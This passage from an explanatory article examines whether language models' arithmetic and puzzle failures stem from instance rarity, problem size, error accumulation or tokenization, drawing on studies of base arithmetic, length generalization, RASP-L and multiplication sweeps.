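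A model might fail in base 9 because it ignores the instruction and adds in base 10. To check for this, the researchers asked each model which number comes next after a given one, choosing 200 numbers per base that test whether the model knows when to carry. When asked to answer directly, GPT-4 passed this check 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the base, but its accuracy on the sums varied far more:

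| GPT-4, no written steps | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number correct (%) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit sum correct (%) | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |

GPT-3.5 passed 96.5% of the checks in base 8 but got only 8.3% of the sums right. The results for Claude and PaLM 2 are harder to interpret because these models often failed the checks. In base 9, for example, Claude passed less than half of them.

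The bases may not be equally difficult. Wu and colleagues note that base 11 has an extra digit to deal with, and that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. But if difficulty rose or fell steadily with the base, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 would be between its accuracy in bases 8 and 10, and it was far lower than in either. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, whereas bases 9 and 11 are seldom used. Rarity fits this pattern much better than difficulty does, although Wu and colleagues did not count how often each base appears in any training data.

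The bases also differed slightly in how often their sums involved a carry. Outside base 10, the researchers kept only sums whose answer would be wrong in base 10. Every sum in bases 8 and 9 therefore involves a carry, while about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 10 don't. This can't account for the gap, since GPT-4 got all the base-10 sums right, with or without carries.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer sums, which gives a real version of the two-by-two design. In this test, GPT-4 wrote out its steps:

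| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Accuracy fell with length in every base and was much lower in the unfamiliar bases at every length, so both size and base matter. The gap between base 10 and base 16 grew from 24 points at two digits to 74 points at four.

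Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 because GPT-4 had memorized answers. That seems unlikely for four-digit sums, of which there are 81 million. A higher error rate per column would also make accuracy fall faster in the rare bases. If errors were equally likely in every column, doubling the number of columns would roughly square the accuracy. In base 9, this predicts 14.9% on four-digit sums, and GPT-4 achieved 14.6%. In base 16, it predicts 54.8%, but GPT-4 achieved 9.1%. A constant error rate alone can't explain the base-16 result, but these figures don't show whether GPT-4 switched to another method or made more mistakes per column as the sums got longer.

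With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose sharply, to 99.9% in base 8 and to between 87% and 89% in bases 9, 11 and 16. This fits the weak form of the rarity hypothesis.

Newer models have probably closed much of this gap on small problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one of a set of number puzzles in bases other than ten. But in an example from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its steps for 411 + 421200 in base 5 and got 422211 instead of 422111. One example doesn't show how often such errors occur, or whether they would be less frequent in base 10.

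### The same word problem with different numbers

Models can have very different accuracies even on two small instances that need identical steps. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on this problem: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions by changing only *N* and *M*, neither larger than 7, and ran each version at least 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style.

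GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while most other models scored below 40%. Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models were misreading the numbers or the family relationships by keeping the first sentence and asking easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has. On these questions, the large differences between versions mostly disappeared.

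Neither size nor the number of steps can explain these results. Rarity might, if the models had seen some pairs of numbers in similar riddles more often than others, but the researchers did not count how often each pair appeared. They describe the differences as a failure to generalize, meaning that the models didn't recognize the same problem in all four versions. This describes the failure more than it explains why one pair of numbers should be so much harder than another.

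One of their experiments comes closer to testing rarity because it changed what a model had seen in training. Llama 3.1 8B originally got almost none of the four versions right. After further training on examples of the problem, it got most of them right nearly every time, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did badly on a similar problem involving both Alice and Bob. Making the problem common in training raised accuracy without making the problem easier, but the benefit was narrow.

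Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern without this extra training. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included their problem, but Anthropic released the model only a month after they published the problem, which left little time to include it.

Newer reasoning models do better, with some exceptions. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on six versions of a problem about male and female friends, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, with large differences between versions. A smaller model trained on its output, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 94% on a standard test of competition mathematics and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less between versions. Both o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this and two harder problems. OpenAI has not published their training data, so they may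 have seen similar problems before. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026.

This is a reason to test more than one instance per size in a size sweep. If changing two small numbers can take a model from nearly 100% accuracy to nearly 0%, a drop between one 7-item problem and one 8-item problem may have nothing to do with size.

### How many instances a test needs

Random variation can also create a gap between two groups or hide one. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and a researcher tests it on *n* independent instances, the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

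√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 8 percentage points with 25 instances and about 3 points with 200. A researcher with 25 instances per size could easily measure 88% at one size and 72% at the next when the true accuracy is 80% at both.

To compare two groups with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of instances needed in each is roughly

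(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 instances per group, compared with about 80 for 80% from 60% and nearly 1,100 for 80% from 75%.

Testing whether the rarity gap is larger for large instances than for small ones takes more data, because all four measurements contribute error. With accuracies around 70% to 80%, detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps takes about 580 instances in each of the four groups, or about 2,300 in total.

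By this standard, Wu and colleagues' 1,000 sums per base are plenty, with a standard error of at most 1.6 points. McCoy and colleagues' 30 lists per length are too few to detect a modest difference between two lengths, but enough to detect a gap as large as 97% versus 17%. Ait Hou and colleagues had 20 lists for each combination of length and item type. They consider this a small sample for estimates of a single combination, and base their main claims on pooled groups of 300.

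Running the same instance many times does not replace testing more instances. Nezhurina and colleagues ran GPT-4 60 times on each version of their problem, which measured its accuracy on each version quite precisely, but they had only four versions and name this lack of variety as a key limitation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 50 problems for each combination of base (7 or 10), operation (addition or multiplication) and length (1 to 10 digits), and gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. They were studying repeated attempts, but the same design would suit a test of rarity against size.

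How much those 32 attempts add depends on whether the model fails at random or always on the same problems. If it has an 80% chance of solving every problem, each of the 1,600 attempts at one combination adds information, and the standard error is 1 point. If it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, the repeats add nothing, and the standard error is 5.7 points, the same as with one attempt per problem. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once over repeated attempts, so both kinds of failure probably occur. A researcher with a fixed budget should generally spend it on new problems and keep a few repeats to find out which kind of failure is occurring.

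## Training a model on small instances and testing it on larger ones

Researchers who build the training data themselves know exactly how rare every instance is. They usually train a small model from scratch only on instances up to a chosen size, then compare its accuracy on instances within that range and on larger ones. Success on the larger instances is called *length generalization*. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, trains models to add binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

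Larger instances also need more work, so a fair test requires a second model trained on the larger sizes. If that model does well, the larger instances are not too hard for a model of that kind.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One task was to keep track of nested brackets up to four levels deep. The models learned it at every size up to 256 when they trained on strings of that size, but models trained only on sizes up to 32 had limited ability to generalize to longer strings. Another task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The models often could not even fit their training examples for parity, so a lack of long training strings cannot explain that failure, though it can explain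 the one on brackets.

In these experiments the larger instances are missing from the training data, while on the web they are usually present but rare. A model that fails after seeing no ten-digit sums might succeed after seeing a few thousand.

### Sums

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained models on additions and subtractions of the numbers 0 to 9, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, solved every problem, including those four. Barron and White then tested this model on problems with numbers up to 19, where at least one number had two digits. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right.

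They conclude that the model had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic. But the new problems also looked different from the training questions, where every number had one digit and so the plus sign was always in the same place. A model that relied on that position would fail on 12 + 3 even if it could carry correctly.

The larger models, with about 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, solved all 196 problems they had trained on and none of the four that were left out. One of those four, 5 + 7, is no larger than the other sums, so the models probably failed on it because it was missing from training. However, only four problems were left out, and the models had seen each training problem thousands of times, which encourages memorization.

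*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) tested the effect of layout directly. It trained a tiny model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. The model therefore saw every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. It got 92% of these sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. The numbers and carries were the same, so neither the size of the numbers nor the difficulty of the sums can explain the drop.

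Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44%. The model still got every genuine three-digit sum wrong when nothing carried into the hundreds, as in 241 + 320. Further training on examples chosen to correct particular mistakes brought accuracy on three-digit sums to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. So the unfamiliar layout was only one of several problems the model had with longer numbers, and it had hidden the others.

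Writing out the steps does not necessarily help. The models in Kasliwal's *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) learned to split numbers into hundreds, tens and ones before adding them. After long training, they got 88% to 100% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 999, but their accuracy fell to 0.00% on four-digit numbers. A four-digit sum written this way needs a step for the thousands, which the training examples did not include.

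### Puzzles

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two older language models, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. They trained the models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, then tested them on new puzzles of those sizes and on puzzles of sizes 8 to 10. At each step, a model received the current position and the goal and had to produce the next position. It had to reach the goal using only legal moves, and at most twice the minimum number of them.

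Only Blocks World was substantially learned. A T5 model pretrained on ordinary text solved 97% of the new puzzles within the training range. Beyond that range, it solved 84% at sizes 8 and 9, and 75% at size 10. GPT-2 solved 21% to 25% within the range and none beyond it.

On the other three puzzles, the models barely learned to solve the small instances. The best result on the Tower of Hanoi was one solved test puzzle out of nine, and that puzzle had a single disk. In Checker Jumping, the models solved only puzzles that started in the finished position, and in River Crossing they solved none. These failures are not evidence about length generalization, which can be tested only after a model has learned the small instances.

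Mannem and colleagues attribute the success on Blocks World partly to its simple rules. Whether a block can move depends only on the top of its stack. The solutions are also short, so fewer errors accumulate.

The shortest solutions averaged 5.9 moves at sizes 1 to 7 and 8.7 moves at sizes 8 to 10. A constant error rate per step that gives 97% accuracy over 5.9 moves would give about 96% over 8.7. T5 solved only 81% of the larger puzzles, so it must have made more mistakes per step. Either the unfamiliar size caused this or the steps were harder with more blocks on the table. The study did not include a model trained on sizes 8 to 10, which could have settled the question.

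The unseen instances were also larger in all these experiments except Shintani's layout test and the four missing sums. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes an experiment in which the rare instances were the easiest. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four board until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions, each starting from a random board. The boards were all the same size but varied in how far they were from being solved.

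The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Rarity can explain a failure on a one-move puzzle, but error accumulation and difficulty can't. The model had in a sense encountered such positions, since every training solution passes through one just before the end, but it had probably never seen one as a starting board. The model in Shintani's experiment likewise failed on a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form.

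### The RASP-L proposal

The transformer architecture makes some procedures much easier to carry out than others, which may explain why models extend to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer all positions can gather information from earlier positions in parallel.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the tasks on which transformers easily generalize from small instances to larger ones. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its programs have no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. A program can check which of two positions comes first or move to a neighbouring position, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

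They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- The task has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only within the training range.

The idea behind this is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data, so the model will work at every length if that program does.

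A model can count from one number to another using a procedure that works for lists of any length. Given 2 and 5, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. It can look up the two endpoints, check whether the last number it wrote is the final one, and add 1 if it isn't. A transformer trained on lists of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on lists of 100. The endpoints in training ranged from 0 to 155, so the model had seen the numbers before and only the length of the list was new. When all the training lists had the same length, the model did not generalize at all.

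In Zhou and colleagues' tests of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of 1s, transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more digits longer than those they had trained on. The natural method is to go through the digits one at a time and switch between "odd" and "even" at every 1, which needs a loop. A model could instead add up all the digits at once, but longer strings can produce larger totals than any in its training data.

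Neither long lists nor long strings of digits appeared in training, yet the model handled only one of them. So the effect of rarity depends on the task. A model can do well on sizes it has never seen if it has learned a method that works at any size.

Zhou and colleagues could not use the conjecture to predict how far a model would generalize beyond its training sizes, and finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that a large transformer starts out with a chaotic mixture of many computations, and that training might not find the simple one among them.

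### Number formats and position codes

Ordinary addition is difficult for a transformer because it has to find the two digits that belong in the same column and write the first digit of the answer before working out the carries from the right.

Zhou and colleagues addressed both problems by putting matching letters in front of the digits, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and having the model write the answer backwards, as b1a9. They then tested sums of 50-digit numbers with the longest possible chains of carries. Most models got these right once they had trained on numbers of more than 40 digits. With the letters but without the reversed answer, models failed on these sums until the researchers made long chains of carries more common in the training data. The failures were therefore partly due to the rarity of long carry chains, not just to the length of the numbers.

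For parity, the researchers had the models write a running "odd" or "even" as they went through the string. With these steps, every model trained on strings of up to 40 digits solved strings of 50. But written steps lowered accuracy on the task of finding the most frequent item in a list, because the steps needed a more complicated program than the answer did.

A second approach changes the *position code*, the information that tells a transformer where each token is. A simple code numbers the tokens from the start of the text, so the code for a given column of a sum changes with the length of the numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) helps the model line up the columns by numbering the digits within each number. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers with 100 or more digits. *Position Coupling* (2024) uses the structure of addition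 in a similar way. Its models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy, and those trained on up to 30 digits reached 200 digits. Two simpler codes did not work well on longer numbers in the same tests.

These codes work because the researchers build part of what they already know about addition into the model. There may be no code that suits every task. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine position codes with three model sizes, and none of the codes worked across all their tasks. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that extending far beyond the training range reliably is still difficult, even with careful tuning.

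Other researchers have changed the model itself. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. This improved length generalization on tasks such as addition and parity. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of trainable model, which writes a symbol and moves at each step. Some training runs produced models that could add 5,000-digit numbers after seeing none longer than five digits. Short examples can therefore be enough to learn an exact method if the model has a suitable structure.

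### How many examples are enough

Later work has replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more formal language based on counting. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard tool for studying such questions and a good predictor of which tasks extend to longer inputs. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any of the six other theories they tested. It wrongly predicted failure on a task in which the model finds an earlier copy of a symbol and repeats whatever came after it.

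C-RASP predicts whether a model should generalize, but not how much training the model needs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that some of the successes it predicts might require an astronomically large training set.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculated how the number and the length of training examples trade off in a simplified transformer. Suppose the input uses *s* different symbols. The theory gives a threshold length *C*, which depends on the model and the task. If all the training examples are shorter than *C*, it cannot guarantee generalization however many there are. At length *C*, the guarantee requires a number of examples on the order of *s*^*C*. Increasing the length from *C* to *sC* reduces that number by a factor of at least

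*s*^*C* / 2.

For instance, with two symbols and a threshold of 20, increasing the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of examples required by a factor of at least 500,000. Experiments with ordinary small transformers, tested at five times their training length, showed the same kind of trade-off.

This suggests that a model could learn a lot from large instances even if they are quite rare in its training data. But Henry and colleagues compared sets of longer strings with sets of shorter ones, whereas web text mixes a few large instances with many small ones. A model might learn a shortcut from the small ones first.

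The number of examples a model needs also depends on the task's difficulty. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to halve even numbers and to turn odd numbers *n* into 3*n* + 1. The test used new numbers from the same range, so it did not measure generalization to longer numbers. To reach 90% accuracy, the models needed about 410 training numbers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8. In base 6, the carry out of each column depends only on the digit in that column, while in base 8 a carry can pass through several columns. Accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two kinds of problem that are equally rare in training, because one takes more examples to learn.

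### From small models to large ones

Results from small models trained on one task may not carry over to models pretrained on much of the web. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the limits also hold for pretrained models. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on copying and lookup tasks with inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The results matched the theory's predictions. For example, the model still copied strings perfectly if no symbol occurred twice, but its accuracy fell on strings with repeated symbols.

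Larger models showed some of the same weakness. Llama and Qwen models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly at lengths of up to 50. When copying meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, they sometimes made mistakes, nearly always at a token that also appeared elsewhere in the paragraph with a different token after it. Veitsman and colleagues did not examine these models' training data, so they could not say which lengths were outside the training range.

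Altabaa and colleagues compared small transformers with five large general models, which had to answer without a chain of thought. In this selection of their results, "yes" means that the best model or training run scored above 90%, after an adjustment for guessing where needed:

| Task | Small models trained at the test size | Small models trained up to size 32, tested up to 256 | Large general models, tested up to 128 |
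|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the digits 1? | yes | yes | yes |
| Are most of the digits 1? | yes | yes | no |
| Track brackets up to four deep | yes | no | no |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | no | no | no |
| Does a network contain a given link? | no | no | yes |

The large models failed at one task that small models could solve on instances eight times the size of those they were trained on, and succeeded at another that small models could not learn. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but not binary addition. Results from small models that answer without reasoning first therefore can't be applied directly to a reasoning model.

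Pretraining may also help a model with problem sizes it has rarely seen. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that length generalization can transfer between related tasks. In SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, this effect grew stronger with more pretraining on ordinary text. A large model might therefore learn something useful for long sums from other long texts. If so, counting only the long sums in its training data would underestimate how much of that data is relevant.

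Studies that further train pretrained models on small puzzles report mixed results. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could solve cubes scrambled with four or five. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved on puzzle grids larger than those it had trained on. But in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), models did worse as the researchers added boxes to the puzzle game Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper. All these models may have seen larger puzzles during pretraining, so the researchers did not know exactly how rare the test instances were.

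## Arithmetic with longer numbers

Researchers don't need a model's training data to measure how its accuracy changes as numbers get longer. Bie and colleagues tested frontier models from 2025 with prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer," using 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and most models made errors by 20 digits.

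To use code, Gemini had to choose the right operation and copy two numbers of up to 100 digits exactly. It could evidently do both, so its errors without code probably came from carrying out the addition.

### Setting up a sweep

Tests that vary the number of digits are informative only if everything else stays the same. Addition and multiplication need separate tests because an extra digit adds a different amount of work to each.

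The choice of numbers matters too. Bie and colleagues drew both numbers at random from all those with exactly the right number of digits. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran a similar sweep on Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives 9999 + 0001 as an example of a four-digit sum. If numbers can start with zeros, some sums counted as long include short numbers. Random sampling also leaves out some kinds of number almost entirely. Round numbers, for example, rarely appear because a random ten-digit number contains fewer than one zero on average.

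When the numbers are small, researchers can use every possible problem instead of a sample. *Close enough?*, the October 2026 study of multiplication errors, used all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, but only 3,000 of the 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers.

The researcher also has to decide whether the model may write out its steps. Asking for "just the answer" doesn't rule out written steps, because a reasoning model can reason at length before showing its answer. Solved examples in the prompt can affect accuracy as much as the problem does. In July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported that Qwen3.5-397B got 0% of four-digit multiplications right without written steps or solved examples, and 90.6% with ten examples. When the researchers accessed the same model through an outside service, it scored 99.3%.

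A sweep also needs a rule about code and calculators. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, points out that a model with a calculator may still do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong. A sweep that allows tools therefore partly measures when the model uses them.

### The work in a sum and in a product

Adding 347 and 586 by hand takes three column sums. The units give 7 + 6 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we again write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 933.

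Multiplying the same two numbers takes three rows:

- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 500 = 173,500

The rows add up to 203,342. Each row multiplies all three digits of 347 by one digit of 586, so the calculation needs nine single-digit products as well as the additions. With *d* digits in each number, addition needs *d* column sums and long multiplication needs *d*² single-digit products, or 10 and 100 respectively for ten-digit numbers.

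A model that gets each of these steps right 99% of the time would get about 90% of ten-digit sums right but only 37% of ten-digit products, even ignoring the additions at the end. Error accumulation therefore predicts that multiplication will fail at much shorter lengths than addition, whatever the training data contain.

The individual steps of multiplication also get harder. When we add two numbers, no column carries more than 1. *Close enough?* shows that in 99 × 99, the tens column comes to 170 and carries 17. Longer numbers put more products into the middle columns, so the carries can be larger still. A multiplication sweep therefore increases both the number of steps and their difficulty.

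### How models split numbers into tokens

Two models can split the same number into different tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

Models with three-digit tokens usually group the digits from the left. This works badly for addition, because place value runs from the right. Take 6214 + 5873 = 12087. Grouped from the right, the sum is

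6|214 + 5|873 = 12|087.

The last groups add up to 1087, which gives 087 and a carry, and the first groups give 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. This is ordinary column addition with three digits to a column. Grouped from the left, it becomes

621|4 + 587|3 = 120|87.

The extra digit in the answer now shifts the grouping, so neither group in the answer comes from adding the two groups above it. *IGC* (2025) describes this grouping in Llama 3.1 8B and notes that a digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number, which is much harder to learn.

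*Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites experiments in which accuracy improved when researchers reversed the digit grouping or gave each digit its own token. Users can get a similar effect by typing commas, which *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) reports can improve accuracy on whole-number arithmetic by up to 20%. Commas don't change the numbers or the calculation, so part of the usual drop in accuracy on long numbers must come from how the models split them into tokens. That part of the drop reflects a kind of flaw in the test, though the same flaw also affects users.

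The effect can also distort how accuracy changes with number length in a sweep. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, checks whether a number is split where grouping its digits in threes from the right would split it. For 1234567, grouping from the right splits after the 1 and the 4, while grouping from the left splits after the 3 and the 6, so none of the splits match. For 123456, both methods split after the 3. Grouping from the left matches place value only when the number of digits is a multiple of three, so a model might do better at six or nine digits than at seven or eight for reasons unrelated to difficulty or rarity.

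The size of a model's number tokens also affects how rare a calculation is in its training data. A model with single-digit tokens has only 100 pairs of digits to learn to add, and every long sum gives it practice with several of them, while a model with three-digit tokens has a million pairs of groups to learn, each far rarer. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models with three-digit tokens still process units, tens and hundreds along separate internal pathways, so they don't have to learn each pair separately. On simple additions, Llama 3 8B, with three-digit tokens, got 100% right, and Gemma 2 9B, with single-digit tokens, got 98.5%.

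The way numbers are split may matter more for multiplication than for addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models that read numbers digit by digit with models that read each whole number as one specially designed token. Its scores give credit for close answers, so they don't show how many answers were exactly right. In one training set-up, both models scored 0.965 on addition, but on multiplication the digit-by-digit model scored 0.797 and the single-token model scored 0.985.

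### Products without written steps

Without written steps, a model has to do the whole calculation in its fixed number of layers, apart from whatever it can work out while writing the digits of the answer. Most models manage three-digit products in this setting and even frontier models fail at five digits, but at four digits they differ widely. These are some of the results that *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reported in July 2026, on 1,000 problems with ten solved examples in the prompt:

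| Model | Four-digit products correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 |

The scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 may be too high. These models sometimes wrote out steps despite being told not to, and the researchers discarded those answers, which may have removed harder problems.

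The paper gives no scores for five-digit numbers. If GPT-5.5's errors came at a constant rate per single-digit product, its 98.5% accuracy on four-digit numbers (16 products) would imply about 97.7% on five-digit numbers (25 products). A sharp drop at five digits would need another explanation, such as harder steps, a calculation too long for the model's layers, or a lack of training on multiplications of that size.

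Sato instead looked for the smallest problem that a model gets wrong. His *zero-error horizon* is the largest *n* for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to *n*. For GPT-5.2 without written steps, it was 126 in January 2026. The model got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. One error among the 253 products in which the larger number is 127 is enough to keep the horizon at 126, so the horizon doesn't show that accuracy collapses beyond that point.

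The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. Average accuracy, by contrast, depends on the range of products that the researcher chooses to test. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 look almost equally good on products up to 20 × 20, but they score 93.2% and 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99.

Sato also tested rarity by counting how often each product appears in C4, a public collection of web text. The rank correlation between this count and whether a model got the product right was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.04 for the largest. He concludes that larger models rely less on memory and more on a procedure.

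But much of this decline comes from the statistics. A model that gets nearly everything right leaves little variation to correlate with anything. If no two products had the same count, the highest possible correlation for a model with accuracy *a* would be

√(3*a*(1 − *a*)).

This ceiling is 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 55% right, and 0.20 for the largest. The smallest model's correlation was therefore about 31% of its ceiling, and the largest model's was about 18%. The link with rarity weakened, but by much less than the raw correlations did.

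Even the remaining link may not be due to rarity, since common products also tend to be easier, and C4 is only a stand-in for Qwen's training data. Sato's strongest evidence that the model relies on memory is a single error. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 20 but gave 42 for 1 × 21. Multiplying by 1 is easy, so neither difficulty nor error accumulation is likely to explain the mistake.

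### Digits and non-zero digits

Multiplying 40,000 by 30,000 takes one single-digit product and some care with the zeros, while multiplying 47,382 by 36,915 takes 25. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used this difference to vary length and work separately. Their problems include numbers with no zeros, numbers that end in zeros and numbers with zeros in the middle. They define the *load* of a problem as

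*C* = total digits × non-zero digits,

counting the digits of both numbers. For 47 × 36, this gives 4 × 4 = 16. For 347 × 586 it gives 36, and a quarter of that is nine, the number of single-digit products in the worked example. In general, a quarter of the load is an upper limit on the number of non-zero single-digit products.

They fitted a curve for each model that predicts accuracy from the load, and reported the load at which predicted accuracy falls to 50%. The last three columns of this table apply their April 2026 curves to numbers without zeros:

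| Model | 50% load, numerals | 50% load, number words | 3 × 3 digits (%) | 4 × 4 digits (%) | 5 × 5 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 52.9 | 91 | 18 | under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 90 | 21 | under 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 99 | 68 | under 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 98 | 67 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 97 | 72 | 8 |

Based on the same curves, all five models should get 40,000 × 30,000 right nearly every time. Its load is only 20, even though it has as many digits as the products in the last column. If they do get it right, length alone can't be the cause of the failures.

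However, part of this result follows from how the curves are built. They depend only on the load, so they predict high accuracy for any long number with few non-zero digits, whether or not the models achieve it. Balter and colleagues don't report accuracy on such numbers separately. The load explains roughly half or more of the variation for most models, so other causes may also contribute.

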